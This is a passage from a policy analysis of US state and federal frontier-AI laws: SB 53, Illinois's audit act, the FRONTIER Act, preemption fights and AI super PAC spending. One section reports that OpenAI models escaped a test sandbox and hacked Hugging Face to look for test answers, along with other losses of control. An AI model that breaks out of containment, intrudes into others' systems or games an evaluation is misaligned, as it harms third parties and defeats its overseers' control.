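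| Trans fat | Clear in medical statistics | Food manufacturers, later restaurants | Federal decision to remove it after 12 years |
| Carbon emissions | Gradual and global | Whole economies | A carbon price after 5 to 18 years, in countries that adopted one |
| Frontier AI | The worst harms have not happened | A handful of developers | Models change within months |

Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator could examine every one of them, which the EPA never managed with 30,000 facilities. But a few rich companies can organise against a law more easily than thousands of small ones, and each can speak to a governor directly. Disclosure also makes harm less visible in frontier AI than in any of the other fields. Their disclosure laws counted harm that was already taking place, while an AI safety plan describes how a company hopes to prevent it. Incident reports are closer to breach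 notices, and a single serious one could have the effect that ChoicePoint's letters had in 2005.

The largest difference may be how fast AI changes. Twelve years was an acceptable wait for trans fat, although people died because of the delay, because the oils stayed the same and the knowledge gained from the label was still useful at the end. If the same sequence took that long for AI, the final rules would cover systems that no longer exist.

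### What separates building from crowding out

The mild rules that helped bring about stricter ones produced facts that outsiders could use. Breach letters, pounds of benzene and grams of trans fat all let someone show that a named company, or a whole industry, still had a problem. The figures had to be specific and comparable, but they could be incomplete, as the toxics inventory shows. New York's voluntary trans fat campaign had almost no effect on restaurants, but it still led to a stricter rule because the city had measured the result.

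It also helped when the first rule made the second cheaper to comply with. Food companies that had already changed their recipes had little reason to defend the oils. But if companies can satisfy a notice duty by sending a letter, without changing how they collect data, they still have as much to lose from a stricter privacy law.

Crowding out was most likely when people thought the mild measure solved the problem. Raimi notes that the effects are often small, and that they tend to disappear when people learn how little the milder measure achieves or see both measures as steps towards the same goal. The experiments on voluntary programmes are consistent with this, since a programme looks most complete when every company has joined. A sponsor who describes a transparency law as the answer to catastrophic risk therefore makes the next bill harder to pass than a sponsor who calls the same law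 a first step.

The effect of a mild rule also depends on how close a strict one is to success. If the strict rule has no chance of passing, a mild one can do it little harm and may prepare for it. A mild rule does the most harm when the strict one is close to success and undecided people can use the mild one as a reason to reject it, as may have happened with Switzerland's reporting law in 2020. But a strict proposal that is close to success can also make the compromise stronger. California's legislators passed a broad privacy law in 2018 because the alternative was Mactaggart's ballot measure, and they had only days to act before it qualified for the November vote.

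## Have AI transparency laws led to stricter ones?

Only one transparency law on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53, has been followed by a stricter one. Illinois legislators took most of its text and added yearly outside audits. Chatbot laws also became stricter between 2025 and 2026. It is unclear whether the earlier laws led to the stricter ones. Legislators had proposed audits before SB 53 became law, and very little information about AI safety had come out under SB 53 by the time Illinois acted.

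### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, 110–0, and the Senate passed it 52–5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of the act repeats what California and New York already require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three laws as versions of one template, with nearly identical definitions and thresholds.

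Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

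The new duty is the audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
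- The auditor can see whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking.
- The report must describe and explain any material departure from the act. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the plan.
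- The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

This addresses a weakness in the California law, which gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation had identified that weakness in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

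But the Illinois auditor checks compliance, which doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a company's plan promises to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but sets a lenient passing score. The auditor would check that the company ran the tests and applied the score, but the act does not ask the auditor to decide whether the score should have been stricter. Developers still set much of their own standard, as they do in California.

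| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Local rules on frontier models | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |
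| Power to block a release because a model is unsafe | No | No | No |

The audit duty may also create the kind of interest group that climate researchers consider important for later, stricter rules. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit. They advise developers to look for audit firms now. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. Both steps would give a new auditing industry work, but a client alert is only evidence that lawyers expect that industry to grow. Nobody has yet shown that auditors are lobbying for audit laws in other states.

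### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI supported the Illinois law, although it had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" and asked California to align state rules with national standards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It then backed the laws in New York and Illinois.

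In this strategy, which OpenAI calls *reverse federalism*, states adopt compatible versions of the same core protections while Congress is deadlocked, and those protections eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that it "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". States have often tried out policies that Congress later adopted. But it is unusual for a regulated company to encourage this, and OpenAI had warned about the number of state bills a year earlier.

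OpenAI's conduct is close to the best available test of whether a law changes companies' interests. The company declined to support a transparency law, had to comply with it, and then supported a stricter one elsewhere. Complying with the first law probably made it easier to support the second. Latham & Watkins estimates that a developer already equipped to comply with the California and New York laws can comply with Illinois's for more than a year without significant new spending.

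But the company may also have wanted to influence Congress, and a few similar state laws are a better model for federal law than fifty different ones. Its support for the Illinois law therefore fits two of the predictions about feedback equally well: that developers want their rivals bound by the same rules, and that they want a standard that limits further demands.

The Illinois legislature tried to protect its audit requirement from a weaker federal standard. All three states let developers follow certain federal rules instead of the state's, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois allows this only if the federal rules require audits at least as rigorous as its own. Congress could still override that condition.

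### Chatbot laws move from notices to bans and lawsuits

Rules for chatbots tightened faster than rules for frontier models. In 2025, Maine's law required little more than a notice that a chatbot is not a person. In 2026, Washington's HB 2225 required a similar notice and also barred companies from using manipulative techniques that draw children into emotional relationships with companion chatbots. People can sue over violations under the state's consumer protection act. Oregon's SB 1546, from the same year, lets harmed users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Colorado also passed a chatbot bill, in the same session in which it replaced its high-risk AI act.

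The change was less sudden than these examples suggest, because the notices and the stronger rules developed partly side by side, in different states. Nevada and Illinois had already banned some uses of AI in therapy in 2025, and California's SB 243, signed that October, let injured users of companion chatbots sue.

It is also doubtful that the notices led to the bans. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Washington and Oregon legislatures passed their bills within about ten weeks. Companies do not have to send California their first yearly reports on users at risk of suicide until July 2027, so legislators elsewhere could not have learned from them. The bans more likely resulted from lawsuits that parents filed against Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 after their teenage children died by suicide. Those cases gave legislators identifiable victims, and would have done so without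 any earlier law.

Earlier laws could still have helped later ones by giving drafters a template. A sponsor in Oregon could reuse the definition of a companion chatbot and the right to sue from California's law. In this case copying spread a fairly strong provision, whereas in consumer privacy most states copied a law that gave consumers no right to sue.

### Connecticut and other bills of 2026

Connecticut also enacted an AI law in 2026, after Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had stopped broader bills for two years. The act, SB 5, sets fairly narrow rules on many subjects, including companion chatbots, notices about automated decisions in employment, and protection for frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not revive the general risk-management duties that its supporters sought in 2024. On frontier models, it adopts one part of SB 53, the whistleblower protection,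 and does not require audits.

Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill, would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It died in 2026 after the White House opposed it, so the spread of California's approach to other states depended on more than how light its requirements were.

California's legislature approved SB 813 on 31 August 2026, less than a year after removing audits from SB 53. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes the bill as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Such a framework can be much weaker than Illinois's requirement that every large developer hire an auditor, but it could help the same auditing industry grow.

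SB 813 is weak evidence that SB 53 led to further AI legislation, because its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced it in 2025 and it passed its first chamber before SB 53 became law. In explaining the 2026 vote, he pointed to the federal government's failure to assess AI risks. The bill does show that the legislature was still willing to pass another AI safety law after SB 53.

### One template, with the same gaps

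The spread of SB 53's text makes stricter rules harder to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models everywhere. A fourth state can now copy the text with little political risk, while a sponsor who wants something different must explain why three large states were wrong.

Only New York and Illinois have enacted a full version of SB 53 since California did, and they used it in opposite ways. Governor Hochul used SB 53's text to weaken New York's bill, while Illinois's legislators added audits to the same text.

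None of the three states can block a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. If an Illinois auditor finds that a company ignored its own plan, the attorney general may seek a fine, but the model can stay on the market. Illinois goes further than SB 53 in checking what companies do, but the release ban in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act is no closer to becoming law.

Illinois also barred its cities and counties from making their own rules, declaring the regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power. This probably does little to weaken protection against catastrophic risk, since few city councils have the staff or the desire to supervise the training of large models. The ban would matter more if courts read it broadly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarises it as preventing local governments from "regulating AI", which might include a city's rules on software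 that landlords or employers use.

### Did lawmakers treat the matter as settled?

Some officials answered demands for stronger rules by pointing to SB 53. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047. A spokesperson replied that the question left out his signing of SB 53, but added that the law "was designed to be updated". At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said people had held up SB 53 as California's protection against such attacks even though it had large gaps, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

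The theory of crowding out predicts this argument, but the argument did not end the debate. Bauer-Kahan used the hearing to expose the law's limits, and the legislature approved SB 813 three weeks later. Americans for Responsible Innovation quote Newsom himself as saying in 2025 that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in early September the sponsors of the California and New York laws, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, joined Illinois representative Daniel Didech in calling for an industry-wide safety pact. They clearly did not think their laws were enough. However, a pact is voluntary, and experiments in other fields suggest that a pact every company joins is especially likely to reduce demand for regulation.

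Some people also worry that laws and warnings about catastrophe distract from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different dangers.

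Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. The legislative record fits this result, since several states passed chatbot laws in the same year that frontier-risk laws spread.

The experiments do not show whether passing a weak law on catastrophic risk makes a strong one less likely. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI's dangers but did not tell anyone that a law already addressed them. Hearing that the state has acted may lower concern, even if reading a headline may raise it. Legislators also have few days in a session, and can choose one subject over another without any change in public opinion.

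### What SB 53 did not reveal

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with their usual safety filters switched off, in a supposedly isolated environment. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

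OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Bauer-Kahan described the threshold at the hearing as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The actual threshold is lower for a loss of control, which must be reported if it injures even one person, but this attack injured nobody.

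The gap came partly from the amendments of September 2025, one of which limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly. Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, told Mission Local he believed that bill would have covered the hack. That is plausible, because SB 1047 counted some events that raised the risk of a disaster without causing one. Illinois's 72-hour deadline would not have helped either, because the state copied SB 53's list of incidents, in which a loss of control has to cause death or injury.

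The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to disclose its part. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases where its models had entered other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that this information had come from voluntary disclosure. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether his office had received any reports through the secure portal set up under SB 53, he described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. She had said earlier that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with the law.

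OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had detected irregular behaviour in May. The two organisations agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A statutory auditor in Illinois will have a right to the material needed for the audit, so a company should find it harder to exclude its compliance from review. The auditor would still have no duty to investigate an incident that breaks no rule.

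The plans that companies publish under SB 53 have been more useful to outsiders than the incident reports they file. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required for a model with high hacking ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

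That dispute shows the value and the weakness of requiring a company to follow its own plan. Outsiders could compare the company's promise with its release, but the company had written the promise and could defend itself by interpreting it. A company can also change its promises. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

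California's separate law on training data has a similar problem. It requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it does not specify how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. Even so, xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. A vague disclosure requirement can therefore lead to a lawsuit without giving the public much information.

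### A failure that became an argument

The gap in SB 53 led OpenAI, whose case the law had not covered, to ask for a stricter one. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

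At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic had raised another possible change. She asked whether the computing threshold should be lower, since one of the models in Anthropic's own incidents was not a frontier model. She said she worked on the technical side, so this was not a formal proposal from the company.

OpenAI's request is the clearest sign that an existing law can make the next one easier to propose. The company could ask for a specific amendment because SB 53 already had a reporting system, an agency to receive reports and a definition to extend. However, the hack would have created pressure for regulation even if California had passed nothing. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to act on it.

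### Enforcement under other laws

In November 2025, soon after California passed its new AI laws, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce them, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). This gives some support to the prediction that a transparency law builds expertise in government, but SB 53 was only one of several AI laws he was preparing to enforce.

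The California Attorney General's first major case over the hack uses older law. On 16 November 2026, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

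SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to pursue a breach of another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 imposes a similar duty to follow a published plan. But the older laws have clear advantages here because they do not require a death, an injury or a reportable incident, and a nuisance order can change how a company operates, while SB 53 allows only fines.

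The facts in the complaint also came largely from outside SB 53's reporting system. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had subpoenaed the company, and he complains that it answered mostly with public material and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required reports of those losses of control, the state might have known about some of them before the attack.

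Others are using general laws in the same way. A few days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Eight other states, including Arizona and West Virginia, had separately sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media. None of the eight states has a law like SB 53, so a state can act against an AI developer without first passing a transparency law, at least once the harm is public.

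### What one audit law can show

We can say that one law led to a stricter one only if the earlier law helped overcome a barrier to the later one. Illinois clearly had such a barrier in 2025, when its audit bill, HB 3506, stayed in committee. A year later, the legislature passed an audit requirement with no votes against it in the House.

SB 53 may have helped by supplying text that other states had already adopted and by making developers build most of the systems they would need in Illinois. The audit then became one addition to a familiar law. OpenAI's support is consistent with this.

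The information disclosed under SB 53 probably contributed little to stricter laws. California does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incident reports until 2027. The state learned about the Hugging Face hack from other sources, and the hack began three days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, so it cannot explain that law. State expertise is also an unlikely cause, because Illinois officials had no earlier frontier law of their own to learn from.

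HB 3506 is the strongest reason for caution, because it shows that some Illinois legislators wanted audits before SB 53 became law. They could have found the idea in SB 1047. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew wide attention by finding serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and growing alarm may have changed their colleagues' minds. Hochul had signed New York's weaker text in March, and the Illinois bill reached Pritzker in June. The alarm could therefore explain why Illinois went further than New York, even if SB 53 had no influence.

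One stricter law in one year disproves the claim that a transparency law always prevents a stricter one. It doesn't show how often transparency laws help, or whether Illinois would have acted without California's example. Records of the negotiations over SB 315 would be more informative than another count of laws. If legislators who had resisted HB 3506 dropped their objections because companies were already complying with SB 53, that would be direct evidence that the transparency law helped the stricter one pass. If they changed their minds because of what new models could do, or because OpenAI supported the bill for its own reasons, then SB 53 contributed much less.

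## Do state rules provoke federal override and organised opposition?

State laws on frontier AI could hinder stronger ones in two ways. Congress could take the text that California, New York and Illinois share, make it national law and forbid states to go further. Or the regulated companies could organise against the next bill by lobbying and paying for campaigns against the legislators who sponsor it. Both have begun, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, and the main bill before it was stricter than any state's law.

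### From a moratorium to a federal safety bill

The first federal attempt to stop state AI laws would not have replaced them with federal rules. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on such laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending act, and the House passed it. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts who co-wrote the main House bill on frontier AI. The margin overstates the Senate's support for state regulation, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter one fell through.

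No state had a frontier-risk law when the Senate voted on the moratorium, so such laws cannot have provoked it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 almost three months later. Colorado's high-risk act and the large number of state bills are more likely causes.

The White House next tried to put the ban into a defence bill, according to Trahan, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instead. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used this one to put pressure on states. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over AI laws that the government considers unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the government considers too burdensome.

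The order did not stop large Democratic states from enacting frontier AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. White House pressure may matter more in Republican states. In Utah, HB 286 failed after the White House opposed it. In court, the Justice Department sided with xAI against Colorado's 2024 act, which addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

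In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommended that Congress override state laws that burden AI development but opposed any new federal rulemaking body. Zweifel-Keegan observes that within three months the administration had changed its mind about overseeing the most advanced models.

By then Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had written a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June. Zweifel-Keegan described the draft as an attempt to "nationalize the model" that the states were working out, with similar rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. Its fines would have been far higher than the states', at up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the draft would have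 barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could cover all three frontier laws but would not affect rules for companion chatbots.

Safety and consumer groups attacked the Obernolte-Trahan draft for limiting state authority in exchange for a national standard. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal". Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

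The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its effect on state law, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases. They introduced the revised bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, had criticised the June draft but called the new version "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in another statement on the site.

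The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the bill draws heavily on state law. The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and follows that act's definition of catastrophic risk almost point by point. But it imposes duties that go well beyond those in the state laws.

| Provision | Strictest of the three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The developer sets its own standard | Must meet federal minimum requirements |
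| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance, in Illinois | Yearly audit, and for the largest developers a continuing assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | Reportable, with no mention of injury |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No power | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
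| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension |

The continuing assessment would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private evaluator that the Commerce Department licenses. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. A provisional suspension could last 45 days and a final one 90, though the secretary could renew the final suspension after a new finding.

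Congress moved slowly on AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

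Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

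The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. This complicates its record as a supporter of SB 53, since a developer can back a state law and still want Congress to stop states from adding to it.

Trahan wrote on 1 December that she was updating the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would give evaluators a permanent presence inside the largest companies and make developers report near misses as well as incidents. The government could also order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer had failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, without waiting until a disaster was imminent. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

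### A federal floor and a federal ceiling

Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. If the federal rule is a *floor*, states can set stricter rules, so developers must still meet the Illinois deadline. A *ceiling* would make 15 days the deadline everywhere and prevent Illinois from requiring faster reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The clause appears to reach existing laws too, despite the word "new", because a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what it targets. The bill preserves laws of general application, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and laws that protect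 children.

Liability and bans on unsafe releases are not among the three subjects, so going by the summary, a state might still be able to hold developers liable for a catastrophe or revive the release ban that Newsom and Hochul rejected. Oddly, states would then lose the modest laws they have managed to enact but keep the power to pass stronger ones. Developers would certainly argue in court that the federal system leaves no room for such laws.

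A ceiling does less harm if it is high, and this one would be higher than any state's present law. The greater danger comes later, because much of the bill's strength depends on minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official would write. That official could raise the thresholds so that fewer companies were covered, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If the department wrote weak requirements or enforced them poorly, no state could compensate with stronger rules of its own. Illinois could add an audit to SB 53's text because California's decision to leave it out didn't bind other states. The June draft's restrictions on states would have expired after three years, but the summary of the July bill lists no expiry date.

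### The patchwork argument

Supporters of a ceiling argue that differing state laws burden companies that operate nationally. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" among the bill's purposes. The argument is strongest for rules about how companies build models. A company can give a chatbot a different notice in each state, but it trains a model once and releases it across the country. One state's rule on training therefore affects people in other states, whose legislators had no say in it. Fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would also be hardest on small developers, who have fewer lawyers.

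The executive order invoked a constitutional version of the argument. Courts have long held that the Constitution, by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, implicitly limits what states can do. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although farmers in other states raise most of the pork that Californians eat. That decision makes it hard to defeat a state law merely by showing that it changes how out-of-state companies work. A challenge is more likely to succeed if the law favours local firms, but the frontier laws do not, and most of the companies they regulate are Californian.

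Frontier developers barely face a patchwork of state rules. Only 28 of the 144 AI laws of 2025 put specific duties on private developers or deployers, and the three frontier laws largely share one text. Where those three differ, they rarely conflict. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. Trahan adds that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and California is still home to many of the leading AI companies. This is weak evidence about cost, because the law has been in force for less than a year and few companies would move over a duty to publish documents, but it does count against the more alarming predictions.

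State laws vary much more on chatbots, automated decisions and AI in health care than on frontier AI. Yet the federal proposals of June and July would have left most of those laws in place and displaced the three frontier laws, which largely agree. The burden of inconsistent rules therefore can't fully explain which laws the sponsors chose to displace. A better explanation is that they expect the next frontier laws to differ more than the first three did. In Trahan's words, state lawmakers are now asking "how far they can go". That prospect is why supporters of stricter rules would want to keep the states free to act and why developers would want a federal override soon.

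### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Opponents of state AI laws also organised for elections through Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs*, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, although OpenAI itself supported the Illinois audit law.

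The timing fits the theory that laws lead their opponents to organise. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act two months before, and SB 53 was moving through the California Assembly. But the Senate had also just rejected the moratorium, which gave the industry a separate reason to try to change who sat in Congress.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, a frontier-risk law, with Andrew Gounardes. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him when he ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a slightly lower count from The Intercept, in which the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' total spending in the primaries.

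Bores lost, but his defeat is weak evidence of whether voters punish AI regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who wanted fewer rules had no reason to prefer him. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores thought that all this money had drawn more attention to AI. Other state legislators may still be discouraged from sponsoring an audit bill, since few of them could count on $15 million in help if they then ran for Congress.

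Of the two best-known sponsors of frontier-risk laws, only Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will sit in the next Congress. In November he won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Pelosi had criticised SB 1047 and endorsed his opponent.

Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general-election race also failed. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

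Groups that favour regulation probably outspent the industry's side in disclosed spending, though trackers disagree about the totals. Stan cites $79 million for all AI super PACs. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. The industry figure may be too low because, according to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

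White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. AI groups supplied less than a third of the $250 million in her title, so the result is at least as much evidence about cryptocurrency money as about AI money.

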